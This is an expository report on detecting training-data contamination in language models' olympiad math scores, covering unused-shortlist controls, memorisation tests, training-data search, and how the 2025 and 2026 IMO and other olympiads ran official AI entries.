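Using problems from other contests could shorten the wait. Dekoninck and colleagues' corpus includes problems from the Balkan olympiad's shortlist and a private list from the Romanian Master of Mathematics. The same method would work for any contest that publishes its exam and keeps its unused problems secret for a known period.

With so few problems, an evaluator may prefer an exact test to a formula. There are 736,281 ways to choose six problems from 31, and a computer can calculate $\Delta$ for each and count how many give a value at least as large as the jury's actual choice. This test is valid if, without exposure, A's advantage over B would be unrelated to which problems the jury chose. That assumption is safer if the evaluator compares only selections whose mix of topics and difficulty is similar to the jury's.

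### Leaks from training camps

The control group is sound only if model A has not seen the unused problems. The most obvious risk is that national teams use them during the embargo. In the Canadian Mathematical Society's *2025 Samuel Beatty Report* (2025), a student at a training camp in Banff describes mock contests whose problems often came from the previous year's shortlist. The US national training camp, MOP (2025), held a mock IMO in June 2025 and marked all the problems confidential until after the July contest.

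The British olympiad body, BMOS, lists its tests from 2016 to 2023 on its page *IMO selection tests* but does not put the papers online. The page notes that some recent papers may include problems still under embargo.

A leaked problem may be hard to recognise. According to MOP's *The ISL guessing game*, a page about a game in which students guess the sources of test problems, the camp often edits shortlist problems to make them easier, harder or just different. A search for the original wording could miss a student's post about an edited version. Problems can also reach developers without appearing on the web, such as through paid contractors.

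Leaks of this kind make the estimate too low. Suppose exposure during training raises A's score on the exposed problems by 30 points. If a fifth of the unused problems leaked into the training data, A's average on that set would rise by 6 points and $\Delta$ would fall to 24. A large positive result would still be evidence of exposure, but a result near zero could mean that both sets were in the training data. Selection tests mostly take place in spring and early summer, so a model released in winter is a safer choice than one released just before the next IMO.

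Older problems that resemble the shortlisted ones can bias the result in the same direction. If a team leader reports already knowing a shortlisted problem, the jury has good reason to keep it off the exam. The problem stays on the shortlist, so the unused set may contain more near-duplicates of public problems than the exam does. The subtraction removes this effect if both models learned equally from the near-duplicates, but A is newer and has probably trained on more olympiad material, which would raise its score on the unused set and lower $\Delta$. An evaluator can search for older versions of all 31 problems and repeat the analysis without those that have a close match.

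### The cost of marking

Marking proofs is most of the work. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), which introduced the olympiad test IMO-Bench, lists the cost of evaluation as one of its two main limitations. Dekoninck and colleagues needed 13 expert judges and four weeks to mark 5,062 proofs, or about 97 proofs per judge per week. If two models each made four attempts at 31 problems, they would produce 248 proofs. At the same rate, one judge could mark them all in about two and a half weeks, or two judges could each mark the full set in that time. A research group could manage this, though IMO-level proofs may take longer to mark than the average proof in Dekoninck and colleagues' corpus.

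The exam problems also have marking schemes, which the unused problems lack. vEnhance (2025), drawing on experience as an IMO marker, explains in *IMO 2024 and 2025* that the organisers prepare a scheme for each exam problem covering the typical kinds of partial progress. If judges gave partial credit on the exam problems but not on the others, the marking could create a gap in scores between the two sets. Marking every proof as either correct or incorrect avoids this. Judges still make mistakes, and in Dekoninck and colleagues' corpus two judges disagreed on about one proof in ten.

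AI judges would be cheaper, but they can be too generous on hard problems. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system that officially took part in the 2026 IMO. Two model-based evaluations credited its proofs of problems 3 and 6, but the official graders gave each proof one point. An AI judge may also have seen the exam's official solutions in training but not those of the unused problems. This is probably a minor concern, because when Dekoninck and colleagues gave AI judges the correct solutions, the judges' accuracy changed by between −2.7 and +4.7 points.

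Another option is to mark only final answers. Five of the six problems from 2025 have a number or a set of values as the answer, and only problem 2 is purely a proof problem. *RIMO* (2025) rewrites 335 older IMO problems so that each has a single whole-number answer. Final-answer marking would raise the scores of older models, which often find an answer they can't prove. It would also be more sensitive to contamination. However, some correct answers would be guesses, and there would be fewer problems if the evaluator left out the proof-only ones.

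### Hosted models and the embargo

Testing a hosted model during the embargo requires sending the problems to the developer's servers. This breaks the confidentiality rule even if the developer never trains on the text, and it could spoil the problems for national teams and later tests. Running an open model on an isolated computer avoids this disclosure, but only people already entitled to the shortlist could do it before the embargo ends.

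A test on hosted models would therefore need an agreement with the IMO. Under the IMO's *Regulations* (2025), the jury can amend the general rules for future IMOs, or the IMO Board can approve an exception in the annual regulations, which take precedence.

*LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) proposes a procedure that the agreement could follow. Developers commit to a fixed version of their model before anyone reveals the tasks, organisers run open-weight models centrally, and a published checksum of the encrypted tasks lets outsiders confirm that nobody changed them. For the IMO shortlist, the developer would also have to process the problems in an isolated system, delete the problems and the model's answers, and keep them out of training. The evaluator would have to withhold the model's answers until the embargo ended, because a proof can reveal the problem.

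Organisers have shared problems with evaluators before. Dekoninck and colleagues report that the organisers of the 2025 Putnam and Miklós Schweitzer contests gave MathArena the problems at the time of the competitions. But those problems were about to become public anyway, while a shortlisted problem may have to stay secret for another eleven months.

If developers kept a dated version of each hosted model available until after the next IMO, evaluators would not need early access to the shortlist. They could test that version once the shortlist was published, although outsiders would still have to trust that the developer had not changed the model.

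## Testing whether a model remembers a published paper

If a model has seen a problem before, traces of it can appear in the text the model writes and in the probabilities it assigns to words. An evaluator can look for these traces in a model released after the exam, even without a matching paper or secret problems.

### Completing a problem from its first words

The simplest test gives a model the beginning of a problem and checks whether it writes the rest. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, applied it to Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which many researchers were using for reinforcement learning experiments. They cut each problem after 40%, 60% or 80% of its length and fed the opening to the model as plain text, without chat formatting. The model chose the most probable token at every step, which makes the result repeatable. They counted an exact match when the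 continuation reproduced the missing text, and also computed ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the missing text appears in the continuation in the right order.

One problem asks how many integers $n > 1$ make $2^{24}$ a perfect $n$th power. Given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest of the question word for word and then gave the correct answer, 7. Llama3.1-8B, a model of similar size from Meta, continued with a different question.

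The problem comes from MATH-500, a public set of 500 problems. The table shows the share of problems that each of three models completed exactly after seeing the first 60% of the problem's text.

| Test set | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC (83 problems) | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
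| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version (100 problems) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath (272 problems) | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

Qwen2.5 came out before the 2025 AIME and that version of LiveMathBench. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete more than half of MATH-500 but none of these later problems. The models could also complete hardly any of MinervaMath, an older set, so a model does not necessarily memorise a public test.

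Wu and colleagues also checked whether the continuation contained the correct answer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered four of the thirty 2024 AIME problems when given the whole text, and also four when given only the first 40%, which would rarely be enough to work out the answer. On the 2025 paper, it correctly answered five problems when given the whole text and none when given only the first 40% or 60%. These results agree with the before-and-after comparison, in which the related model QwQ-32B-Preview also did unusually well on the 2024 AIME.

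### What this implied for claimed training gains

In 2025 several research groups reported that reinforcement learning improved Qwen2.5 on MATH-500 even when the rewards were random or wrong. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment. In one run they rewarded each answer with probability one half, whatever it contained. In another they rewarded answers that matched a wrong answer the model often gave. Both runs raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while Llama3.1-8B-Instruct gained little or got worse.

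Some of the gain came from formatting. Before any further training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6% on MATH-500 with the official chat template and 72.2% without it. Training that only offset the template's effect could therefore raise the score by about 20 points.

Wu and colleagues considered two explanations for the rest of the gain from random rewards. Random rewards might help the model retrieve answers it had memorised, or Qwen2.5 might be so good at mathematics that almost any training helps. To test these explanations, they wrote a program to generate a dataset, RandomCalculation, of arithmetic expressions with 1 to 20 steps. The model could not have memorised these problems because they were generated after its release. With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and passed the best of 16 attempts it had made before this training. Random rewards brought no reliable gain,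 and inverted rewards, which penalised correct answers, made performance collapse. The team concluded that contamination was the main reason random rewards had seemed to work.

There is strong evidence that Qwen2.5 had memorised much of MATH-500, but the evidence about the training gains is weaker because RandomCalculation differs from MATH-500 in more than its age. Its problems are long calculations with decimal answers, and the team had to replace the usual right-or-wrong reward with one that gave partial credit for close answers.

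The proposed mechanism also leaves it unclear whether the model remembers the answers or can work them out. The training method limits how far rewards can push a token's probability, here to 20% above or below its starting value. A token with probability 0.85 can never reach its upper limit of 1.02, so random rewards tend to raise it further, while a token with probability 0.5 stays close to where it began. This would strengthen memorised answers, but also any answer the model could already work out with confidence. New word problems as hard as MATH-500 would have made a better comparison.

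Wu and colleagues recommend testing such training methods on uncontaminated problems and on several families of models. *Seirênes* uses the 2026 AIME to try to avoid contamination.

### False alarms on later papers

A model can correctly complete a problem it has never seen if the ending is predictable. Many AIME problems end with a short request such as "Find m + n", which a model that has read past exams can guess. Given the first 80% of each of the thirty 2025 AIME problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed five exactly and Llama3.1-8B completed three, although both models were released before the exam.

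Dated exam papers let evaluators measure the test's false alarm rate, because any flag on a problem the model cannot have seen is a false alarm. In *How Much Is Left Matters*, Anand (2026) ran the completion test on seven open models with the 2025 and 2026 AIME papers. Anand also reported the 2026 results separately, because three of the models came out after the 2025 exam and some of that exam's problems had near-duplicates online.

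None of the 420 pairs of model and problem produced an exact match when the model was given 40% or 60% of the problem. When the model was given 80%, 8.6% of pairs produced an exact match, or 6.2% on the 2026 paper alone. Counting a ROUGE-L score of at least 0.75 as a flag raised more false alarms, with 2.1% of pairs flagged at 60% of the problem and 13.1% at 80%.

Anand gives an upper limit of 0.9% for the false-alarm rate of exact matching at 40% or 60%. This calculation treats the 420 model-problem pairs as independent, but all seven models completed the same 60 problems. With 60 independent trials, the limit would be about 6%.

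The ROUGE-L rule's results depend heavily on how many words are missing. On MATH-500, with 60% of each problem shown, the rule flagged Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31.5% of the problems with at most eight words missing, but only 5.5% of those with at least 25 missing. Anand suggests requiring at least 15 missing words.

Anand also compared models from different families on the same problem to separate recall from guessable endings. A flag counted as specific to a model only if the median ROUGE-L score of models from other families was below 0.5. This reduced the share of flagged MATH-500 problems from 22.6% to 11.4% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and to 1.6% or less for the models outside the Qwen2.5-Instruct family. Wu and colleagues' main finding holds up because it is based on exact matches after models were given the first 60% of a problem, and Anand found a signal specific to Qwen2.5 with a different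 method.

### Measuring how probable a text is

Membership inference tests whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Researchers first used it to study privacy. Early methods for language models assumed that a model assigns a higher probability to a text as a whole if it was trained on that text. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023) introduced Min-K% Prob, which uses only the tokens with the lowest probabilities. An unseen text usually contains a few words to which the model assigns a very low probability, and a memorised text should contain fewer.

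Let $L$ be the K% of tokens in a text $x$ with the lowest probabilities. The score is their average log probability:

$$\text{Min-}K\%(x) = \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{i \in L} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Take a problem of ten tokens with K = 20, so that $L$ has two tokens. If their probabilities are 0.01 and 0.05, the score is about −3.8. If they are 0.2 and 0.4, it is about −1.3. The higher score suggests that the model has seen the text. (*Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), which describes the method, prints this rule the wrong way round.)

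*Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) points out that Min-K% also tends to flag unseen text as training data when it is made of common words. This is a serious weakness when testing olympiad problems, because many of them consist largely of stock phrases about triangles, circles and positive integers.

Researchers usually report how well a detector works as an AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen seen text above a randomly chosen unseen one, so guessing gives 50%. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes a study in which Duan and colleagues tested membership inference on models whose training and test texts came from the same known collection. The results were barely better than guessing, probably because the models had seen most texts about once and because some unseen texts were nearly identical to seen ones.

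A weak signal can be useful when an evaluator combines it over many texts. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) describes methods that average such signals over a suspect set and compare the average with that of a set the model has not seen. But competition papers contain few problems. If scores follow a normal distribution and the detector has an AUC of 55%, an evaluator would need about 500 problems in each set for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is almost 17 years of AIME problems. An AUC of 60% would reduce the number to about 120, or four years.

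### When a detector reads the date

Using papers written after a model's release as the unseen set can mislead, because old and new papers also differ in ways that have nothing to do with the model. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) tried to separate seen from unseen texts in eight published datasets for testing membership inference, without querying any model. Their "blind" methods beat the best published detectors on all eight.

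The clearest case is WikiMIA, the dataset that accompanied Min-K%. Its seen texts come from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017, and its unseen texts from pages about events after the start of 2023. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of unseen texts, the best published detector caught 43.2% of the seen ones. A rule that only looked for dates in the text caught 52.3%, and a classifier based on word counts caught 94.7%. A detector could therefore do well on WikiMIA by recognising old text, without revealing anything about the model's training data. *Gap-K%* (2026) still uses the dataset, along with others.

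Choosing papers from just before and just after a cutoff reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Das and colleagues compared research articles from February and March 2023. The March articles were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4" or a phrase from a conference template. Individual words separated the two months slightly better than the best detector did, though both did poorly.

Olympiad problems often contain the year. The 2025 AIME included a problem about the divisors of 2025, and a problem from the 2026 IMO starts with 2026 integers. A program could sort such problems into old and new by that number alone. A model trained mostly on earlier text may also assign "2026" a lower probability than "2024", which would lower the Min-K% score of the newer problem and make the older one look memorised by comparison.

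Leaving out the year would help, but papers can also differ in topic, length and style. An evaluator can check for this by training a simple word classifier on the old and new problems. If the classifier can tell them apart, a difference in the detector's scores may reflect the same features rather than memory. But with only thirty problems a year, the classifier could easily miss a real difference.

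A better control is an older frozen model, which can correct for differences between the two papers as in the before-and-after comparison. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) uses a similar correction in an experiment on AIME problems from 2021 to 2025. With 120 seen problems and 30 unseen, the split appears to be by year, but the experiment measures the effect of training relative to the model before that training. The correction works less well if the newer year or style is also less predictable to the older model than to the newer one.

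Training on similar exams can cause false alarms too. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) introduced CoDeC, a test that puts other examples from the same dataset in the prompt and measures how the model's confidence changes. Datasets that a model had trained on scored near 100%, but some that it had not trained on reached 60% because it had trained on related text. A new AIME closely resembles decades of older ones, so a middling score would not show that a model had trained on it.

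Anand's false-alarm rates have a narrower version of this problem. There were no exact matches on the AIME when 60% of each problem was shown, but that doesn't guarantee the same result on MATH-500, where a 60% cut leaves eight words or fewer to complete in 36% of problems.

### Comparing the official order with shuffled orders

A model that trained on a whole test file may remember the order of its problems. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023) based a statistical test on this in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*. They joined the items in their published order, measured the probability the model assigned to the text, and repeated this for shuffled orders. If the model had not seen the file and no order was more natural than another, the published order should not be unusually probable compared with the shuffled ones.

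To make the test more sensitive, they split the file into groups of neighbouring items and shuffled only within each group. For each group $i$ they calculated

$$s_i = \log p(\text{published order}) - \text{average of } \log p(\text{shuffled orders})$$

and then tested whether the average $s_i$ was above zero.

Oren and colleagues checked the method by training a small model from scratch on data to which they had added ten test sets, most with about 1,000 items. The method clearly detected every set included at least ten times, and became reliable at around four copies. It detected none of the three sets included once.

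The assumption about order fails for competition papers. Each AIME paper runs roughly from easy to hard, and the IMO puts its easier problems at the start of each day. A model that has read many old papers could learn this pattern and assign a higher probability to the official order than to a shuffled one, even for a paper it has never seen. Oren and colleagues had a similar problem with MMLU, a collection of exam questions. They excluded 14 of its files because their test flagged each one for at least one of two models that could not have trained on it.

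The six IMO problems also have only 720 possible orders, so the test's p-value cannot be lower than 1/720, or about 0.0014, even if the model gives the official order the highest probability. The model may also have seen the problems out of order, because forum users often discuss each one in its own thread. Comparison with an older frozen model could again show how much of the preference comes from the usual arrangement of papers, but it would not fix the limits caused by the small number of orders or the separate threads.

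### Models trained by reinforcement learning

Min-K% works poorly for problems used in reinforcement learning, which does not train the model to reproduce the question. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Self-Critique, a test for contamination from this stage.

It relies on the tendency of reinforcement learning to narrow the range of solutions a model tries. An evaluator first asks for a solution, then shows it to the model and asks for a different one. At each token $t$ of both solutions, the evaluator calculates the entropy

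$$H_t = -\sum_v p_t(v)\log p_t(v)$$

where $p_t(v)$ is the probability of token $v$. It is low when the model is nearly certain what comes next and high when several tokens are plausible. The test then compares the two sequences of entropies, with a penalty if one solution is much longer than the other. If they are very similar, the model may be stuck on a path that training rewarded, and the test flags the problem.

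Tao and colleagues added half of the 2024 AIME and half of the 2025 AIME to a larger training set, then tried to identify which problems they had used. Because the used and unused problems came from the same exams, a detector could not distinguish them by date.

| Detector | AIME 2024, AUC | AIME 2025, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Min-K% | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Recall, an earlier method that adds unseen text before the sample | 0.61 | 0.65 |
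| Self-Critique | 0.72 | 0.72 |

These figures are for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct, Self-Critique scored 0.67 and 0.61. With 15 problems in each half, an AUC from guessing would have a standard error of about 0.11, so 0.72 is only about two standard errors above chance. On either exam, the gap between Self-Critique and Recall could easily be luck. The averages over the study's four datasets are stronger evidence for Self-Critique, which scored 0.70 on the Qwen model against 0.59 for Recall.

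A model could also write two similar solutions to a problem it had never seen if the problem has only one natural method. Tao and colleagues found that, on a set of school-level word problems, Self-Critique worked better on problems with weaker signs of exposure in pretraining. Older olympiad problems may have entered the training data both during pretraining and afterwards, so they would be harder to classify.

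Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *LaRA*, compare a model's internal representations layer by layer and find that contaminated problems change them in characteristic ways, such as making them more sensitive to small changes in the input. Their detector did better than methods that use only a model's output, but it needs access to the internals, so outsiders cannot use it on most hosted models.

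### Changing the problem

An evaluator can also change a number in a published problem and see whether the model's score falls. If we replace 2025 with 2000 = 2⁴ × 5³ in the AIME divisor problem, there are 20 divisors and the same method gives a probability of

$$1 - \frac{1}{16} - \frac{1}{32} + \frac{1}{256} = \frac{233}{256}$$

The new answer is 233 + 256 = 489. A model that still answers 237 is probably repeating the answer to the original.

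Changing a condition takes more care, because the new problem can have the same answer as the original. For example, if the evaluator asks for the probability that the subset's greatest common divisor is 1, instead of that its least common multiple is 2025, the answer is still 237, because replacing each divisor $d$ with $2025/d$ turns one question into the other.

A fall in the score can also mean that the new version is harder, and an older frozen model can again help correct for this. Even with that correction, the test mainly detects memorised answers. A model that memorised a worked solution can apply the same steps to 2000, and its score would hardly change.

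### Searching the training data, and what a clean result is worth

When a developer publishes its training data, evaluators can search it directly. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) breaks each test question into overlapping strings of 50 characters and counts how many appear in the data. It labels a question clean if fewer than 20% of the strings appear and dirty if at least 80% do. Stock wording can produce matches even when the question itself isn't in the data. Anand found 6,519 copies of "Express your answer as a common fraction" in the training data of the open model OLMo 2.

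Anand therefore searched the same data for longer runs of words from the middle of each MATH-500 problem. Of the 219 problems long enough to contain a 25-word run, 77 (35%) had a match. Most of the matches were in data chosen for mathematics rather than in general web text.

A search of public sites can also help evaluators choose a control paper. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* reports a search that found the Turkish olympiad paper of 16 May 2026 only in the organiser's PDF. A paper with so few public copies is less likely to be in the training data of a model released later that year, although a search cannot rule out private copies.

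*SoftMatcha 2* (2026) presents a search tool that accepts near matches, so it can find some reworded problems. The paper lists 36 test items that an exact search had passed as clean. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked more widely for training items that teach a model how to solve a test problem, however they are worded. They searched all of the post-training data of Olmo 3, OLMo 2's successor, and 1% of its pretraining data. At least 76% of the problems in a Codeforces test set had such a match. The team also reproduced the filters that Anthropic described for Claude Opus 4.5, which removed only 0.78% of the matching pairs. They also found at least 49.5% of a logic test, word for word, in data for reinforcement learning. Olmo's developers have since fixed this error.

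Training a model on reworded test problems can raise its scores. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the problems in MuSR, a reasoning test. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both that half and the half left out of training. When reworded problems made up about four in 10,000 training items, the rate the team estimated for real training data, scores on the left-out half still rose by 10 to 11 points. The effect varied between tests, and nobody has shown that it is as large for olympiad problems. If it is, comparing exposed and unexposed problems from the same contest would understate the benefit of exposure, because scores on both groups would improve.

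Tests that look for exact wording can't reliably detect training on reworded text. In *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026), Min-K% averaged about 56 to 62 on original texts and about 53 to 58 on paraphrases across five older models, where 50 is no better than guessing. A test of the English text would probably do even worse if the model had been trained on a translation.

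Later training can also hide recall of the exact text. Wu and colleagues gave two versions of Qwen3-14B the first 60% of each 2024 AIME problem. The base model completed ten of the thirty problems exactly, and the post-trained model completed none. Anand found a similar pattern in models that DeepSeek made by training Qwen2.5-Math further. These models showed almost no recall of MATH-500, although Wu and colleagues had found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete more than half of its problems.

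If a post-trained model can't complete a published exam's problems, that is only weak evidence that it wasn't trained on them. The same result is more informative for a base model, but companies usually offer only the post-trained version. Qwen3-14B's base model completed none of the 2025 AIME problems when given the first 60% of each, although Qwen3 came out after that exam. This suggests that the exam was not widely copied in its pretraining data, but a developer could still have used the problems in reinforcement learning.

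## Running AI systems on new papers under the organisers' rules

Olympiad organisers keep their problems secret until the exam, so a company cannot have trained a model on them beforehand. Organisers can therefore test even an unreleased model whose developer discloses nothing about its training data. They hand over the paper at a fixed time, require answers within hours and mark the answers themselves. Several olympiads have run tests like this since 2025, under rules that vary greatly in strictness.

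### What organisers can control

The test works only if nobody outside the embargo has the problems before the handover. If the embargo holds, the developer cannot have used the paper in pretraining or reinforcement learning, or to choose between versions of its model. The embargo therefore also protects against contamination in the later stages of training, where a stated cutoff is least informative and recall tests work poorly.

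A deadline limits what the company can do once it has the paper. In a week, it could have mathematicians solve the problems and then train the model on their solutions. It would struggle to do this with a large model in four and a half hours, the time IMO contestants get for each paper.

| Control | What it prevents, if it works | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Custody until the handover | Training on the paper, or choosing a model by its score on it | Training on near-duplicates |
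| Handover when the contestants start | Use of solutions that contestants post after the exam | Leaks from the company to contestants |
| Short deadline | Retraining on the problems | Very large amounts of computing in parallel |
| No internet access | Looking up similar problems or posted solutions | Recall of older material |
| No human help | Hints, corrections and a person's choice of the best answer | General advice that staff wrote beforehand |
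| Official marking | Generous marking by the developer | A correct proof that the system produced with forbidden help |
| Publication of every entrant's score | Silence about a bad result | Several entries from one company |

Organisers can check the custody of the paper, the times and the marks themselves. But if a company runs the model on its own computers, the organisers cannot see whether somebody edited a proof or the model searched the web. They have to trust the company, inspect its records or run the model on their own machines.

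### The 2025 IMO

OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported scoring 35 out of 42 points on the 2025 IMO, enough for a gold medal. Both used experimental models that they had not released. According to the technology site Tomorrow's World Today, Google took part at the IMO's invitation, while OpenAI tested its model independently. The public models that researchers tested on the same problems scored at most 13 points.

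IMO coordinators, who mark contestants' scripts, graded Google's proofs, whereas OpenAI had former IMO medallists grade its proofs. Nobody outside OpenAI could confirm when its model received the problems or how long it worked on them. However, OpenAI announced its score on 19 July, three days after the second exam, which left little time to train a model on the problems. MathArena makes the same argument from speed for its public tests.

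Google said it gave its model a curated collection of good solutions to mathematics problems and added general tips on IMO problems to its instructions, in a statement quoted by Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models. Neither company's model used tools or the internet. Human contestants get plenty of such tips from coaches, and the tips are not help with a particular problem, but they show why a ban on human help has to specify when it starts.

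The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed Google's 35 points in a statement that Google published and the newspaper Dawn reported. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* also quotes him as saying that the IMO "cannot validate the methods", meaning the amount of computing, any human involvement and whether the companies could reproduce their results. The two statements are consistent because the IMO could vouch for the proofs it had read, but not for how a company had produced them.

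The timing of the announcements caused an argument. A volunteer who helped to set and grade the problems complained in a blog post, *IMO 2025* (2025), that one company announced its result within an hour of the students receiving their medals. OpenAI's researchers said that an organiser had asked them to wait until the closing ceremony ended, and that they did. Google waited until 21 July. Its AI chief, Demis Hassabis, wrote that the IMO Board had asked companies to delay their announcements until experts had verified the results and the students had received the recognition they deserved. Both accounts may be accurate, since OpenAI was not part of the official arrangement and had spoken to only one organiser.

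The same volunteer objected to claims that the IMO had "officially graded" AI solutions. At a dinner after the ceremony, employees of another company approached graders with laptops and asked them to mark proofs on the spot. Normal marking is slower. According to vEnhance, who marked problem 3 that year, coordinators solve the problem themselves, agree on a scheme, read about a hundred scripts and then discuss each country's marks with its leader. The scheme for problem 3 was harsh enough that coordinators sometimes had to call over the person in charge of the problem to confirm it to a leader.

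Another coordinator complained that no formal agreement or regulations governed AI participation. The IMO's General Regulations define participants as the contestants and leaders of teams from invited countries, so they don't cover a company's model. The complaint is fair, but it casts more doubt on the word "official" than on the scores. OpenAI and Google both published their proofs, so other mathematicians could check them. Informal marking is most likely to be wrong about partial credit, and neither company claimed any, since both reported full marks on five problems and nothing on the sixth.

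### The 2026 IMO

The arrangements were tighter in Shanghai a year later. Companies had to submit answers within a time limit and received the problems only after the contestants had taken the exam, according to GMA News' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest*, an Agence France-Presse report. Huawei and Xiaohongshu, the company behind the social network RedNote, each reported 42 points out of 42, a score that only seven of the 666 human contestants matched. Xiaohongshu said the rules prohibited human intervention during the test and that the IMO's organisers had graded the solutions.

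Dolinar's confirmation of Huawei's score appears in 中华网's *Agent全球首次满分攻克IMO赛题，华为小艺数学推理能力新跃迁* (2026), an announcement on a Chinese news portal. He wrote that "the solutions from HUAWEI have achieved a perfect score of 42 points". Like his 2025 statements, this one concerns the solutions and their marks. It does not cover the conditions under which Huawei's system wrote them.

NVIDIA also took part officially, and *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* gives a much fuller account of its entry. The organisers supplied the problems as text files, and the system worked without tools or internet access. It scored 30 points, one more than it needed for gold. For each problem, three versions of NVIDIA's model wrote a total of 384 first attempts. Two of the versions then judged the attempts, and the system revised the best ones for up to eight rounds. Finally, all three versions together chose what to submit.

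The system found each of its six submitted proofs within 100 minutes of the start of the session, then searched until the cutoff without finding better proofs of problems 3 and 6. NVIDIA let the search continue after the deadline. After almost eight and a half hours, the system found a new solution to problem 6. Independent mathematicians, who did not have the official marking scheme, gave it 4 points out of 7. By their marking, the extra time would have raised the total from 30 to 33.

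The deadline did not limit computing power in the same way. The competition run used about 4,800 GPU-hours (hours of work by one specialised processor), an average of about 530 processors running at once over two sessions of four and a half hours. The shared time limit makes it hard to retrain the model on the exam, but it does not make the human and machine scores comparable, because a contestant works alone and by hand.

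The three companies also used different kinds of system. 钟 (2026), in *华为小艺AI以满分42分摘得IMO 2026金牌，AI智能体首次满分攻克国际数学奥赛*, describes Huawei's entry as an agent optimised for competitions, with outside tools for algebra and geometric drawing. van Weelie (2026), in *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview*, writes that Xiaohongshu's system also used tools to check and improve its proofs. The organisers therefore seem to have allowed tools, and NVIDIA's 30 points came under stricter conditions than the other two scores.

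Internet access would matter more for contamination. Solutions to the first three problems could have appeared online on the evening after the first exam, before a company that started late had finished. NVIDIA's system could not have found them. Neither Agence France-Presse nor 钟 says whether the other two systems could search the web.

In its account, NVIDIA also does not say whether the organisers recorded the model versions before the exam. A missing record matters less here than in a public test, because custody of the problems stops a developer from training any version on them. But without a record, outsiders cannot confirm that a model later released under the same name is the one used in the exam.

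Xiaohongshu's release shows how easily a published model can be confused with the one that earned the score. On 22 July, Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that the model was still in beta and that the company planned to publish it. A version came out on 14 August, but van Weelie points out that a different branch of the model had earned the 42 points, inside software that Xiaohongshu built for the purpose. Testing the August version therefore can't confirm or refute the original result.

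Public models did just as well. Claude Opus 5 did so in Anthropic's own test, and Agence France-Presse quotes the investor Deedy Das as saying that four leading systems each scored 42 when he gave them the questions. In *AutoFyn Technical Report*, models other than the one that wrote the proofs audited each proof, and three past IMO medallists reviewed the audits. The official results make these unofficial ones easier to believe. If two systems could solve the whole paper within hours of first receiving it, a strong public model would not need to have seen the problems in training to do the same, though a particular model may still have seen them.

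### Physics and programming

Huawei also entered the theory exam of the 2026 International Physics Olympiad. According to 千龙网's *华为小艺在国际物理奥赛 IPhO 2026高分超出理论金牌线，展现硬核物理推理实力* (2026), its system sat the same paper as the students, was marked to official standards, and scored 28.6 out of 30. Six public models had scored slightly higher in Zhao and colleagues' tests. The difference may be due to the marking as much as the models, since physics answers also earn partial credit.

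Programming contests are easier to run this way because a computer marks the answers. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) reports that a system called Ultra-CC competed live during the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics, with the same time limits, submission platform and internet restrictions as the contestants. It scored 535.4 points, compared with 498.27 for the best human contestant and a gold-medal threshold of 361.12.

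After the contest, the team repeated the test with its standard method, without the changes it had made for the live event. These runs averaged 521.72 points and ranged from 495.0 to 545.8. The lowest was slightly below the best human score, so a single live run could have placed the system behind the top human, although every run would have won gold comfortably. The live score also provides a check on the later ones, because a much higher score after the tasks became public could reflect exposure to them. The later average was a little lower than the live score.

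### The AI Models Track of 2026

The most detailed rules come from the International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (IOAI), a contest for high-school students. Its AI Models Track ran alongside the student contest in Astana, with sessions scheduled for 4 and 6 August 2026. In each six-hour session, an AI system had to solve three tasks by writing code that trains machine-learning models. Companies ran their AI systems on their own hardware, but Kaggle, a platform for data-science contests, ran and scored the submitted code. Each system could make up to 50 submissions per task.

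Companies received the tasks at the start of the matching student round, so no contestant could have posted a solution before the AI systems began. This protects against contamination better than handing over the tasks after the exam would. But the organisers had to trust companies with the tasks while students were still working on them. The rules forbade companies from sharing the tasks before IOAI published them.

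IOAI's *AI Model Track*, a page of answers for entrants, allowed operators to enter only a short starting prompt supplied by IOAI and, if the system stopped, a second standard prompt. Operators could watch the output and restart a failed service, but could not correct the code. The rules did not ban internet access or outside tools, but companies had to declare them, along with any human-written prompts and supporting software.

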